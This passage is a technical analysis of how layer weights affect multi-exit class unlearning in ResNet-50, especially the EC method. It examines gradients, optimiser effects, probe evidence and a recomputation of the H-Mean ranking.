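The best evidence on a network like EC's comes from Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* They attached classifiers along a ResNet-50 and measured the cosine similarity between each classifier's gradient and the total gradient. When they trained everything together from scratch, the middle classifiers' gradients were most similar to the total. When they trained the backbone first and then everything together, the deepest classifiers' gradients were most similar. EC also starts from a trained backbone, so its later losses may dominate the shared stages even with uniform weights. The equal-size assumption would then be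 wrong, because the later losses would have larger gradients than the earlier ones. But cosine similarity measures direction rather than size, and nobody has reported the same measurement for a forgetting loss.

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, found that late layers hold most of the squared forget gradient in ResNet-18. However, this measure is a sum over parameters, and late layers have far more of them.

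Gradients can also point in different directions. Stage 3 receives two, one from its own loss and one from the final loss. Suppose each has length 1 before weighting:

| Angle between the two gradients | Rising | Uniform | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Right angles | 1.28 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Opposite | 0.2, along the final loss's gradient | 0 | 0.2, along stage 3's own gradient |

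In the last case, rising and inverted weights produce updates of equal size in opposite directions. When losses conflict, the layer weights determine which loss sets the direction of the update.

Conflict between losses in early-exit networks can hurt either shallow or deep layers. *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) describes early classifiers that stay under-trained because they receive weak or conflicting signals through the shared parameters. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020) warns that a demanding classification loss at a shallow layer can pull its features towards short-term objectives. *The Shallow End* (2016) used weights that increase with depth on a residual network for much the same reason, arguing that shallow layers discriminate poorly between classes and that large weights there may hurt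 performance. Rising weights therefore predate their use in unlearning, and they were partly meant to keep shallow losses from harming the network.

Noise accumulates even when the gradients are uncorrelated. Li and colleagues show that the variances of such gradients add, each multiplied by the square of its layer weight. If every loss's gradient has the same variance before weighting, stage 1's gradient has 1.84 times the variance of stage 4's under rising weights, 4 times under uniform weights and 46 times under inverted weights.

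### One weight for forgetting and retaining

Each layer weight multiplies both of EC's losses, so switching from rising to inverted weights moves the forgetting signal towards the input and also cuts the coefficient on the final classifier's cross-entropy loss from 1.5 to 0.3. The final classifier is the only one EC keeps. If retain accuracy or the features change after the switch, either loss could be responsible.

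How much this matters depends on how closely the two gradients align. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) reports that the cosine between the forget-loss and retain-loss gradients is low when the forget set is a whole class, and high when it is a random 10% of the data or, for language models, facts about invented authors. The low cosine suggests that in class unlearning the two objectives mostly act on different directions in parameter space, so a larger layer weight strengthens both instead of making them cancel. However, EC uses a different form of forgetting loss, and the cosine between its gradient and the retain gradient could differ at each stage.

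A cleaner design would use separate layer weights for forgetting and retention. *PURGE* (2026) comes close. Its forgetting loss averages the squared distance between forget activations and the mean retain activations over $L$ layers, so each layer has a weight of $1/L$. A separate loss on the network's outputs protects the retain set, so changing the layer weights would alter only the forgetting loss. The same is true at stages 1 to 3 of the version of EC that applies cross-entropy only at the final classifier, but Lee and colleagues compared layer weights only in the full version.

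### Layer weights and the optimiser

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate, $\eta$, so doubling every layer weight has the same effect as doubling $\eta$. This complicates comparisons between sets of weights with different totals. The rising and inverted weights each add up to 2.4, but the uniform weights add up to 2.0. Uniform weights of 0.6 would have matched the other totals. Lee and colleagues list one learning rate for EC and do not report retuning it for each set of weights, so under plain gradient descent the uniform run also took a smaller overall step.

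Adam, a very common alternative, works differently. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two running averages for each parameter, $m$ for its gradient and $v$ for its squared gradient, and take a step of

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the gradient by $c$ multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ by $c$, so the factor cancels apart from the effect of $\epsilon$. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states this for a different factor on every parameter, provided that each factor is positive and stays constant during training.

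In EC, only one loss reaches stage 4, so $w_4$ multiplies that stage's whole gradient by a constant, which Adam cancels. The fivefold difference between rising and inverted weights at stage 4, the largest in the table of totals, would disappear. Adam also cancels the weights for the final classifier and each auxiliary module, since each receives a single weighted loss. The weights could still affect stage 4 indirectly, by changing the features that stages 1 to 3 pass to it.

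At stages 1 to 3, Adam cancels the total of the layer weights but not each layer's share of it. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests the same distinction on three data sources whose losses have different scales. Switching from plain gradient descent to Adam did not correct the imbalance, because Adam "rescales the mixture without changing its composition". With a loss that gave the sources equal scale, all three reached the target together in about 10 steps.

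Layer weights can therefore still matter under Adam. Kubaty and colleagues trained with AdamW, a close variant, and tried both rising and falling weights on a ResNet-50 with a trained backbone. Rising weights lowered accuracy by 1.08 points when the network could use only a quarter of its computation and raised it by 0.25 points when it could use all of it. Falling weights raised accuracy by 0.69 points at a quarter of the computation and lowered it by 0.46 points at full computation. These effects are in the expected directions but small.

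Lee and colleagues say that the methods they compared used Adam or SGD (plain gradient descent on random batches), depending on the original implementation, but they don't say which one EC used. The choice of optimizer also affects the comparison with contrastive unlearning. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.0002, so under SGD, EC's larger loss coefficients give it larger steps at stage 4. Under Adam, the larger coefficients don't directly change the step size there, so EC's extra depths would account for more of its results.

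### What the auxiliary modules can absorb

A toy model illustrates how the reduction in a shallow loss might be divided between an auxiliary module and the backbone. Each of the four stages and blocks on a route through EC is a single factor that starts at 1, and unlearning must halve their product. Plain gradient descent changes equal factors equally, so each falls to about 0.84, since $0.84^4 \approx 0.5$.

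Three of the four factors on the route through stage 1 belong to the module. When EC discards them, stage 1 still passes on 84% of the original signal, although the signal measured at the loss had dropped to 50%. The routes through stages 2 and 3 leave 71% and 59%, and only the loss at stage 4 acts entirely on the backbone. Raising $w_1$ doesn't help, because it speeds up the module and the stage in the same proportion. In this model, a shallow loss has less effect on the final network than its layer weight suggests. Real blocks are far more complicated than single numbers and may not contribute equally to the reduction.

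Experiments on early-exit networks show that the parts attached to a backbone can raise accuracy even when the backbone is fixed. Kubaty and colleagues froze the backbone of a small vision transformer and replaced its one-layer intermediate classifiers with larger two-layer ones. Accuracy at a quarter of the full computation rose from 26.35% to 33.96%. When they trained the backbone first and then everything together, the same replacement raised accuracy only from 44.03% to 44.61%. This suggests that the backbone does much of the adapting when it is free to change, so EC's modules need not account for most of the forgetting.

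Freezing the modules during unlearning would test this directly, because the shallow losses could then fall only through changes to the backbone. Lee and colleagues do not report such a run.

### Weighting losses, scaling updates and selecting layers

Papers on unlearning describe several methods as layer-wise or depth-aware, but they do three different things. Under plain gradient descent, the differences are easy to write down:

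| Choice | Change to stage $k$ | Effect of a zero at stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting losses | $-\eta\sum_{l\ge k} w_l\,g_{k,l}$ | Stage 1 still changes, because later losses reach it |
| Scaling updates | $-\eta\,s_k\,g_k$ | Stage 1 stays fixed |
| Selecting layers | $-\eta\,m_k\,g_k$, with $m_k$ equal to 0 or 1 | Stage 1 stays fixed |

Lee and colleagues' setting of (0, 0, 1.0, 1.0) removes the losses at stages 1 and 2, but each of those stages still receives a total weight of 2.0 from the losses at stages 3 and 4, twice as much as stage 4 receives.

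Scaling updates can produce patterns that weighting losses cannot, including larger changes in later stages. For example, Li and colleagues scale gradients to counter their accumulation. In a network with four exits, they multiply the gradients at stages 1 to 4 by 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. With uniform loss weights of 0.5, this would give every stage a total weight of 0.5. They trained using gradient descent with momentum, whereas Adam would cancel constant factors like these unless they multiplied the final step.

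The scale can depend on something other than depth. In *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026) give larger updates to layers whose parameter matrices look statistically stable, wherever they are in the network. The scale can also be applied without a gradient. In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) edit the parameters directly and multiply the edit at stage $l$ of $L$ by $l/L$ and by a measured factor. With five stages, the depth factor rises from 0.2 to 1.0.

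Selecting layers is the all-or-nothing case of layer weighting. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) ranks a language model's layers by the size of the forget gradient relative to the retain gradient and updates only the highest-ranked few. In one test on ResNet-50, *Unmerge* (2026) skips the first 35 of 40 convolutional layers. Other methods use a mask to select individual parameters instead of whole layers. Habbati and colleagues point out that this mask leaves the loss unchanged.

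Evidence for one of these choices does not necessarily support another. If a network can forget a class while stages 1 to 3 stay frozen, that is a reason to restrict the update. It is little reason to use rising layer weights, which leave all four stages free to change and, when the gradients are equal in size, change stage 1 the most.

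## Do deeper layers hold more of what identifies a class?

The case for rising weights rests on a familiar picture of what an image network computes at each depth. Lee and colleagues describe early layers as capturing low-level features and deeper layers as encoding "high-level, class-discriminative features", and they weight the stages accordingly. Spelled out, the argument is:

- Early layers compute features that many classes share.
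- Late layers compute features that are specific to particular classes.
- Forgetting a class should act where the class-specific features are.
- Therefore, the losses at late layers should weigh more.

The two claims about features are fairly well supported for classifiers like ResNet-50. The claim about where forgetting should act is less well supported, and the conclusion requires a further assumption about how losses change parameters.

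### What early and late features respond to

Lee and colleagues cite two older papers for this view. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. They took one feature map at a time (the grid of activations that a single filter produces) and found its nine strongest activations across the validation images. For each one, they set every other activation in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse to see which pixels had caused it.

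Zeiler and Fergus found that layer 2 responded to corners, edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh and text. Layer 4 responded to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varied poses. Even layer 5 did not match classes perfectly, since one of its maps responded to the grass behind the objects. They showed a random selection of maps, so the pictures illustrate a trend but don't measure it.

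They also trained linear classifiers on each layer's frozen features, using other image datasets. On Caltech-256, with 60 training images per class, accuracy rose from 24.6% at layer 1 to 51.3% at layer 4 and 71.7% at layer 7. This supports the hierarchy but fits poorly with the idea that late features are class-specific. The late features worked best on a dataset the network had not trained on, so a feature can be very good at telling classes apart without being specific to any one of them.

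Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, directly tested how specific layers are to the classes they were trained on. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first $n$ layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify B. If this hybrid performed as well as a network trained only on B, the copied layers were general, while worse performance suggested that they were specific to A. As a control, they repeated this with layers copied from the B network.

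The control was essential because it lost accuracy too. With the first four or five layers frozen, new upper layers did worse than the original ones on the same classes. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had learned to work together in a way the new layers could not rediscover alone. The control recovered when all the layers could train. Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B almost perfectly. At layers 3 to 5, most of the loss came from broken co-adaptation, and specificity was the main cause only at layers 6 and 7.

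Co-adaptation suggests that changing the middle layers of a network while holding the rest fixed is risky, regardless of how much class information those layers hold. EC trains all of its stages together, so it should be less affected by this than methods that edit a few layers.

Specificity also depended on which classes were in each half. By the last transferred layer, accuracy had dropped by 8% with random halves and by 25% when one half contained man-made objects and the other natural ones. Most class unlearning experiments pick the forget classes at random, which resembles the 8% case. ImageNet has 118 classes of dog, so most of the late features that respond to a Rottweiler probably also help identify other breeds. Late features are most class-specific when the forget classes are unlike anything in the retain set.

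Early features can be general and still carry traces of the data they were trained on. Yosinski and colleagues also copied layers from the A network and trained the whole hybrid on B for 450,000 steps. On average, it was 1.6 points more accurate on B than a network that had never seen A. The benefit appeared with any number of copied layers from one to seven, and a control given the same extra training did not show it. A was half of ImageNet, far more than a typical forget set, so a few classes would presumably leave a much fainter trace. Still, if the goal is to remove the influence of particular images, it is not safe to assume that early layers are free of it.

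### How readable a class is at each depth

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear probe after every block of a ResNet-50, the architecture used in EC's main experiments. The table shows probe accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes at the end of each stage, next to EC's layer weights.

| Stage | Probe accuracy (%) | Relative to stage 4 | EC's layer weight |
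|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.17 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 24 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 49 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 69 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The match is surprisingly close, given that Lee and colleagues justify their weights by the general hierarchy of features rather than by probe scores. If a layer's weight should reflect how easily a linear classifier can distinguish the classes at that layer, EC's values are about right for this network.

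The probes probably understate what the early stages contain. Before fitting each probe, Alain and Bengio averaged every channel over the positions in the image. This left 256 numbers after stage 1 and 2,048 after stage 4, and discarded all information about where features occurred. Even so, 12% accuracy is about 120 times what random guessing would achieve.

A high probe score also doesn't show that a layer learned anything about a class. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across layers that still had their random starting parameters. Those untrained layers rearranged the input in a way that made the digits easier to separate. A probe measures how easily a class can be read from a layer, whereas unlearning aims to remove what training on that class contributed. This is one reason probes can score so well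 on retrained models.

Later work found that the class doesn't always keep getting easier to read from the features all the way to the last layer. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that sufficiently deep image classifiers split into two parts. The initial layers make the classes linearly separable, and the remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress the features and add little to accuracy. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) describes the same pattern, with training accuracy rising quickly in the first layers and almost levelling off in the deep ones.

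The tunnel's length depends on the network's capacity relative to the difficulty of the task. ResNet-50 had no such plateau on ImageNet, where the probe's error still fell from 41% to 31% within stage 4. The same network could well have a long tunnel on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so layer weights that suit one dataset may not suit another.

The breadth of the category also matters. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) probed a ResNet-152 for the coarse distinction between animals and objects, and probe accuracy levelled off around layer 124. Forgetting a broad category might therefore need less emphasis on the last layers than forgetting one breed of dog.

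In transformers, the best depth varies with the training objective and the test data:

- Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, found that the deeper layers of vision transformers lose probe accuracy mainly when the test images differ from the training data. Most unlearning tests use images of the same kind as the training set, so this should matter little, except in transfer tests like the one on bird species.
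- *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared the components inside each layer as well as the layers themselves. The fixed choice that worked well for vision models was an activation at full depth, while for language models it was a component about 60% of the way through.
- *The Confusion is Real* (2026) reports that the early blocks of a vision transformer became more linearly separable at first and then less so as training went on. The later blocks kept improving.
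- *Listening Forward* (2026) trained audio encoders of three sizes to predict the next patch of sound. The best layer for a probe was near the middle in all three.

Alain and Bengio's explanation for their result fits most of this evidence. The cross-entropy loss directly trains the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, and separability in earlier layers is a by-product. An encoder trained without class labels has no such loss, so there is little reason to expect its classes to be most separable in the last layer.

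### Why an early correction can damage retained classes

*Unmerge* offers a different reason to act late, which is that early changes do more harm. Its method edits the parameters of each layer directly. It runs forget and retain images through the network and finds, for each group, the $k$ directions in which the inputs to a layer vary most. It then subtracts $\alpha T$ from the layer's parameters, where $T$ is a matrix that acts only along the forget directions and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The effect on retain images has an upper bound:

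$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{retain}}\lVert \alpha T x\rVert^2 \;\le\; \alpha^2\left(\mu_1\lVert T P_R\rVert_F^2+\mu_{k+1}\lVert T\rVert_F^2\right).$$

The left side is the average squared change in the layer's output on a retain image. $P_R$ projects onto the $k$ leading retain directions, and $\mu_1\ge\mu_2\ge\dots$ are the average squared sizes of the retain inputs along successive directions. The $\mu_1$ term bounds the change caused by the part of the edit that overlaps with the leading retain directions, and the $\mu_{k+1}$ term bounds the change caused by the rest of the edit.

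For an edit of size 1 along a single forget direction, with $\alpha=1$, $\mu_1=10$ and $\mu_{k+1}=0.5$, the bound is 10 × 0.81 + 0.5 = 8.6 if the projection of that direction onto the retain directions has length 0.9. If the length is 0.5, the bound falls to 3.0.

*Unmerge* argues that early layers are worse to edit, for two reasons. Edges and textures dominate their activations for every class, which makes $\mu_1$ large, so any overlap is damaging. The forget activations also have a heavier tail, so more of their variation lies outside the $k$ leading directions, where the edit cannot reach it. The paper infers these spectral properties from the feature hierarchy and does not tabulate them, but it does measure the overlap. For five tree classes in CIFAR-100, with 16 directions per group, average overlap fell from 0.8–1.0 in stages 1 and 2 of ResNet-50 to 0.4–0.6 in stage 4.

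Part of this fall may reflect the width of the layers. ResNet-50's layers widen from 64 channels to 2,048, and two random sets of 16 directions would overlap by about 0.5 in a 64-dimensional space and about 0.09 in a 2,048-dimensional one. Chance overlap therefore shrinks with depth even if the features become no more specific. An overlap of 0.4–0.6 in stage 4 is high compared with chance, so much of what represents the trees there also represents other classes.

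The practical results favour editing later layers. In ResNet-50, which has 53 convolutional layers, leaving the first 35 or more unedited preserved the drop in forget accuracy and raised accuracy on retain and test images by 2 to 5 points compared with editing every layer. In a vision transformer with 49 linear layers, the best versions left the first 32 or 40 unedited.

These gains were all measured on the network's outputs. *Unmerge* acknowledges that masking the forgotten classes' scores in the original model does just as well on accuracy and membership inference. It also reports that linear probes could still recover the forgotten classes after every approximate method it tested, including its own. Its experiments are therefore good evidence that editing later layers does less harm, but not good evidence that it erases more of what the network learned about a class.

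### Later layers cannot add information

The idea that forgetting should act where class-specific features are also conflicts with a basic result in information theory. Let $B$ be the forget-set label and $Z_l$ the representation at stage $l$, as in the definition of IDI. In a trained network, each stage is a fixed function of the one before it, so the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(Z_1;B)\ \ge\ I(Z_2;B)\ \ge\ I(Z_3;B)\ \ge\ I(Z_4;B).$$

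Deeper layers contain no more information about the label than earlier ones, because processing can destroy that information but not create it. Alain and Bengio explain that probes are still more accurate at deeper layers because the information becomes easier for a simple classifier to use.

Suppose an early layer produces two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and an image belongs to the forget class exactly when they differ. The two numbers determine the label, so they carry one bit of information about it. But no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the best linear probe gets three of the four cases right. If the next layer computes $|a-b|$, a linear probe on its output can get every case right, although the output still carries one bit of information about the label.

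Suppose unlearning makes the later layer output 0 for every image. That layer then carries no information about the class, but $a$ and $b$ are unchanged, so anyone can recover the class by training a small new layer on them. The same applies to any method that changes only the late stages of a network, because it leaves the early representations intact.

Defenders of late forgetting can reply that only accessible information matters in practice. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the bytes in an image file. The bytes contain more information, but only the photograph helps a person escape the lion in time. Likewise, someone who sees only a network's answers gains little from information that stage 1 holds in a tangled form.

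A photograph of a Rottweiler contains enough information to identify the breed, so any early stage that preserves most of the image also preserves that information, even if the network never trained on Rottweilers. Removing it from stage 1 would make the network partly blind to Rottweilers, which retraining without the breed does not do. A sensible target at each depth is therefore to make the class no more accessible than it is in the retrained model.

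Meeting that target in stage 4 alone is not enough if the owner publishes the parameters, because anyone can then discard stage 4 and train a replacement on the output of stage 3. Forgetting should therefore be judged by how many images and how much computation this takes, compared with doing the same to the retrained model. Probing both networks at every stage would give a first answer.

### From late features to late losses

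Even if all the class-specific features are in the late stages and forgetting should act there, this only justifies larger updates to those stages. Loss weights that increase with depth don't guarantee such updates.

Taken literally, the premises also imply that the layer weights for stages 1 to 3 should be close to zero, because early layers that held only shared features would need no forgetting loss. But the reason to supervise those stages at all is that information about the class survives there, which favours giving them a substantial weight.

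*Unmerge*, however, describes a harm that is a reason against a strong early loss. If forget and retain images share most of their early features, a strong forgetting loss at stage 1 will probably distort both. This seems a better argument for weights that increase with depth than the location of class-specific features, because it explains why an early loss should be present but small. It doesn't determine how small, and it also applies to late losses to the extent that they change the early stages.

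### Forgetting an attribute or an individual example

If a request is to forget a colour or a texture rather than a class, *Unmerge* suggests that earlier layers would need to change, but it does not test this. Zeiler and Fergus's pictures are consistent with the suggestion, since colours appeared at layer 2 and textures at layer 3.

*From Edges to Depth* (2026) trained linear probes on the layers of a vision transformer to predict a different attribute, the distance from the camera to each part of a scene. The average error was 0.875 metres at layer 8 and 0.99 metres at layer 12, the last layer, compared with about 1.07 metres for an untrained network. The trained network therefore lost more than half of its layer 8 advantage by the last layer. For an unlearning request about an attribute like this, weights that rise with depth would put the most emphasis on a layer where the attribute is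 relatively hard to read.

The argument for weighting deeper layers more heavily is even weaker when the goal is to forget individual examples, because the model must still recognize their classes. In *Unmerge*, a ResNet-50 retrained without 2,500 CIFAR-100 images, drawn at random from all 100 classes, still classified 74.92% of them correctly, almost the same as its accuracy on test images (74.73%). A correct unlearning method should therefore keep most of the class information about these images.

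The random forget images also had little in common that an edit could target. *Unmerge* scores this by multiplying the share of forget variation that the chosen directions capture by one minus their overlap with the retain directions. The score was 0.170 for the tree classes and 0.071 for the random images. Random labelling lowered accuracy on the random images to 69.80%, but it also made them easier to distinguish from retain images. A membership inference attack did so with an accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.68 on the retrained model.

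A second test removed half of the training images of each tree class. The retrained model correctly classified 70.64% of the removed half and 99.92% of the kept half. One version of *Unmerge*'s method lowered accuracy on both halves to about 72%, so it made the model partly forget trees as a category rather than only the images in the request.

Probes for class labels cannot locate what a network has memorised about one image beyond its class. Alain and Bengio point out that probes work with any set of labels, so a researcher could train one at each depth to tell the forget images from unseen images of the same classes, then repeat the test on the retrained model. If the difference between the two models grew with depth, that would be a reason to weight later layers' losses more when the request is to forget individual images, but the hierarchy from edges to objects gives no reason to expect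 this growth.

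## Rising, uniform and inverted weights compared

Lee and colleagues compared five sets of layer weights by running EC once with each on ResNet-50, with 100 randomly chosen ImageNet-1K classes to forget and both loss coefficients fixed at 1.5. The table arranges the five sets by average depth, which is the mean stage number weighted by the layer weights. For the rising weights, this is (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 1.0)/2.4, or about 3.1.

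Three rows show k-NN transfer accuracy, with the gap from the retrained model in brackets. Lee and colleagues used the bird dataset CUB; Office-Home, which has 65 classes of office and household objects; and DomainNet-126, which has 126 classes shown in photographs, paintings, clipart and sketches.

| | Inverted | Uniform | Rising | Steeper rising | Last two only | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
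| Layer weights, stages 1 to 4 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 | 0, 0, 1.0, 1.0 | – |
| Average depth | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 | – |
| Forget accuracy (%) | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Retain accuracy (%) | 73.49 | 71.03 | 72.63 | 71.03 | 69.66 | 84.47 |
| Test forget accuracy (%) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Test retain accuracy (%) | 74.29 | 72.49 | 73.84 | 72.49 | 71.46 | 77.62 |
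| k-NN, Office-Home | 68.35 (9.98) | 65.60 (12.73) | 76.83 (1.50) | 64.68 (13.65) | 64.79 (13.54) | 78.33 |
| k-NN, CUB | 49.32 (8.40) | 46.73 (5.81) | 44.95 (4.03) | 48.69 (7.77) | 46.40 (5.48) | 40.92 |
| k-NN, DomainNet-126 | 82.84 (0.27) | 81.54 (1.57) | 80.88 (2.23) | 80.71 (2.40) | 80.08 (3.03) | 83.11 |
| CKA with original | 33.49 | 43.20 | 38.68 | 39.92 | 35.73 | 86.19 |
| IDI (absolute) | 0.328 | 0.222 | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
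| H-Mean | 82.51 | 81.40 | 85.75 | 83.35 | 83.74 | – |

Lee and colleagues rank the settings by H-Mean, which combines the nine scores above it. They report that larger weights on deeper layers gave the best result and that uniform and inverted weights did worse. They say this is consistent with the intuition that deeper layers encode more class-discriminative features. They then used the weights (0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0) in all their experiments.

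The three settings that favour deeper layers take the top three places, but moving weight deeper does not always improve H-Mean. From left to right across the table, H-Mean falls from inverted to uniform weights, jumps at the rising weights, and drops again for the two settings that go deeper still. The steeper rising weights are close to the default but score 2.4 points lower, more than half the gap between the best and worst settings. Inverted weights, which completely reverse the recommended pattern, beat uniform weights by 1.1 points.

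### How H-Mean combines the scores

H-Mean is a harmonic mean. Lee and colleagues first convert each result to a score $s_i$ out of 100, where higher is better, and then compute

$$\text{H-Mean} = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/s_i}.$$

The two retain accuracies count as they are. The two forget accuracies, CKA and the three k-NN gaps are each subtracted from 100. The IDI score is 100 × (1 − |IDI|), with a minimum of 10.

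For the rising weights, the nine scores are 100, 72.63, 100, 73.84, 98.50, 95.97, 97.77, 61.32 and 94.90. Their reciprocals add up to 0.10496, so their harmonic mean is 9/0.10496 = 85.75, which matches the published value. The same calculation reproduces the other four results to within 0.01.

A harmonic mean gives low scores extra influence. The harmonic mean of 50 and 100 is 66.7, while their ordinary average is 75. Near the rising weights' results, one more point on the CKA score adds 0.22 to H-Mean, compared with 0.15 for retain accuracy and 0.09 for the IDI score. CKA therefore affects H-Mean more than twice as much as IDI does, although IDI more directly measures what remains of the forget set.

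The order of the five settings does not depend on this choice of average. The ordinary averages of the nine scores are 88.3 for rising weights, 85.9 for the last two stages only, 85.8 for steeper rising weights, 84.7 for inverted weights and 84.2 for uniform weights.

### What changes as the weight moves deeper

IDI depends heavily on the layer weights and has the clearest relation to depth. It falls from 0.328 with inverted weights to 0.222 with uniform weights and 0.051 with the default, then rises slightly to 0.074 and 0.100. Contrastive unlearning, which applies a loss only at the end of the network, scored 0.403, so inverting the weights removes most of EC's advantage over it.

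Accuracy on the retain classes moves in roughly the opposite direction. Inverted weights have the highest retain accuracy of the five settings on both training and test images, and weights on the last two stages have the lowest. k-NN accuracy on DomainNet-126 declines at every step from left to right, from 82.84% to 80.08%, moving further from the retrained model's 83.11%. With inverted weights, the model still correctly classifies about 15 of 5,000 test images from the forgotten classes. This forget accuracy of 0.30% is negligible beside the original model's 76.10%.

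Inverted weights score best when only outputs are compared. Kim and colleagues measure the gap from the retrained model on each of four accuracies, subtract each gap from one and multiply the results, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. Inverted weights score 0.856, compared with 0.848 for rising weights, 0.821 for both uniform and steeper rising weights, and 0.799 for using only the last two stages. The argument for rising weights therefore depends on the feature-level results, mostly IDI.

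Lee and colleagues report only the absolute value of IDI in this comparison, which hides any over-unlearning (a negative IDI). EC can over-unlearn, since the version without auxiliary modules had a raw IDI of −0.233.

The missing signs allow two readings. If every value is positive, the default weights are close to an optimum, and both deeper and shallower weights forget too little. But the last two values could be −0.074 and −0.100, in which case IDI would fall steadily as the weights move deeper, passing zero near the default. Deeper weights would then produce more forgetting, and the best setting would be whichever one ended near the retrained model after 20 epochs. Steeper weights with a shorter run might do equally well. Even the inverted weights' 0.328 could in principle be negative, although their slightly higher forget accuracy makes this less likely.

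The two settings that drop or shrink the shallow losses also complicate the case for supervising every stage. Removing all losses at stages 1 and 2 gave the second-best H-Mean but lowered retain accuracy by 3.0 points, which suggests that the shallow losses help to protect the retain classes. Yet retain accuracy rose by 2.0 points when Lee and colleagues removed only the cross-entropy losses at stages 1 to 3. These two results are hard to reconcile, because cross-entropy is the part of the loss meant to protect the retain classes.

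### Recomputing the ranking

Lee and colleagues publish all nine scores, so readers can check which ones produce the ranking. The table shows the harmonic mean of eight scores, leaving out a different one each time. The last column keeps all nine but changes how CKA is scored.

| Layer weights | Published | Without IDI | Without Office-Home | Without CKA | CKA scored by distance from retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
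| Rising | 85.75 | 84.73 | 84.38 | 90.24 | 83.57 |
| Last two only | 83.74 | 83.01 | 83.41 | 87.03 | 80.28 |
| Steeper rising | 83.35 | 82.32 | 82.98 | 87.58 | 81.85 |
| Inverted | 82.51 | 84.92 | 81.65 | 85.06 | 78.13 |
| Uniform | 81.40 | 81.87 | 80.72 | 86.06 | 81.45 |

Without IDI, inverted weights lead narrowly, 84.92 to 84.73. On this evidence, the case for preferring rising weights to inverted ones depends on IDI. Counting IDI more heavily than the other scores would widen the lead of rising weights beyond the H-Mean margin.

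Office-Home accounts for half of the rising weights' lead over the last two stages, which falls from 2.0 points to 1.0 without it. The rising weights' k-NN accuracy on this dataset is unusually high at 76.83%, while the other four settings lie between 64.68% and 68.35%. A steeper version of the rising weights scores 12 points lower than the default on Office-Home but only 0.2 points lower on DomainNet-126, another collection of objects in several visual styles. Such a small change in layer weights seems unlikely to harm the features for Office-Home that much while barely affecting those for DomainNet-126. Variation between runs is a plausible alternative, but Lee and colleagues report only one run per setting, which is too few to check.

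Inverted weights rank above uniform ones only because of CKA. They have the lowest CKA of the five weightings, at 33.49, and uniform weights have the highest, at 43.20. Without CKA, uniform weights lead inverted ones by a point. Inverted weights therefore deserve fourth place rather than last only if a CKA of 33.49 counts as a success.

### How low should CKA be?

Lee and colleagues compute CKA on test images of the forgotten classes. They treat a lower score as always better, although the retrained model scores 86.19.

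The rule makes sense for superficial methods. DELETE left CKA at 97.19, well above the retrained model's 86.19, so a lower score would have been an improvement, at least until it reached the retrained model's. EC's scores are already 43 to 53 points below the retrained model's with every set of layer weights, so any further drop takes them further from the reference.

The problem is clearest when H-Mean is applied to the retrained model itself. That model has perfect forget accuracies, k-NN gaps and IDI, and higher retain accuracies than EC, but its CKA score is 100 − 86.19 = 13.81, so its H-Mean is 57.3. An algorithm that reproduced the retrained model exactly would therefore rank below all five versions of EC and below contrastive unlearning, for which Lee and colleagues report an H-Mean of 70.68.

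Kim and colleagues instead computed CKA between the unlearned and retrained models and treated a higher value as better, reasoning that a successful method should produce features close to the retrained model's. They suggest similarity to the original model only as a possible proxy when no retrained model exists, but Lee and colleagues had one. Kim and colleagues also found very low similarity to both the original and the retrained model after gradient ascent and random labelling. They interpret this as a collapse of the feature space, which is damage rather than forgetting.

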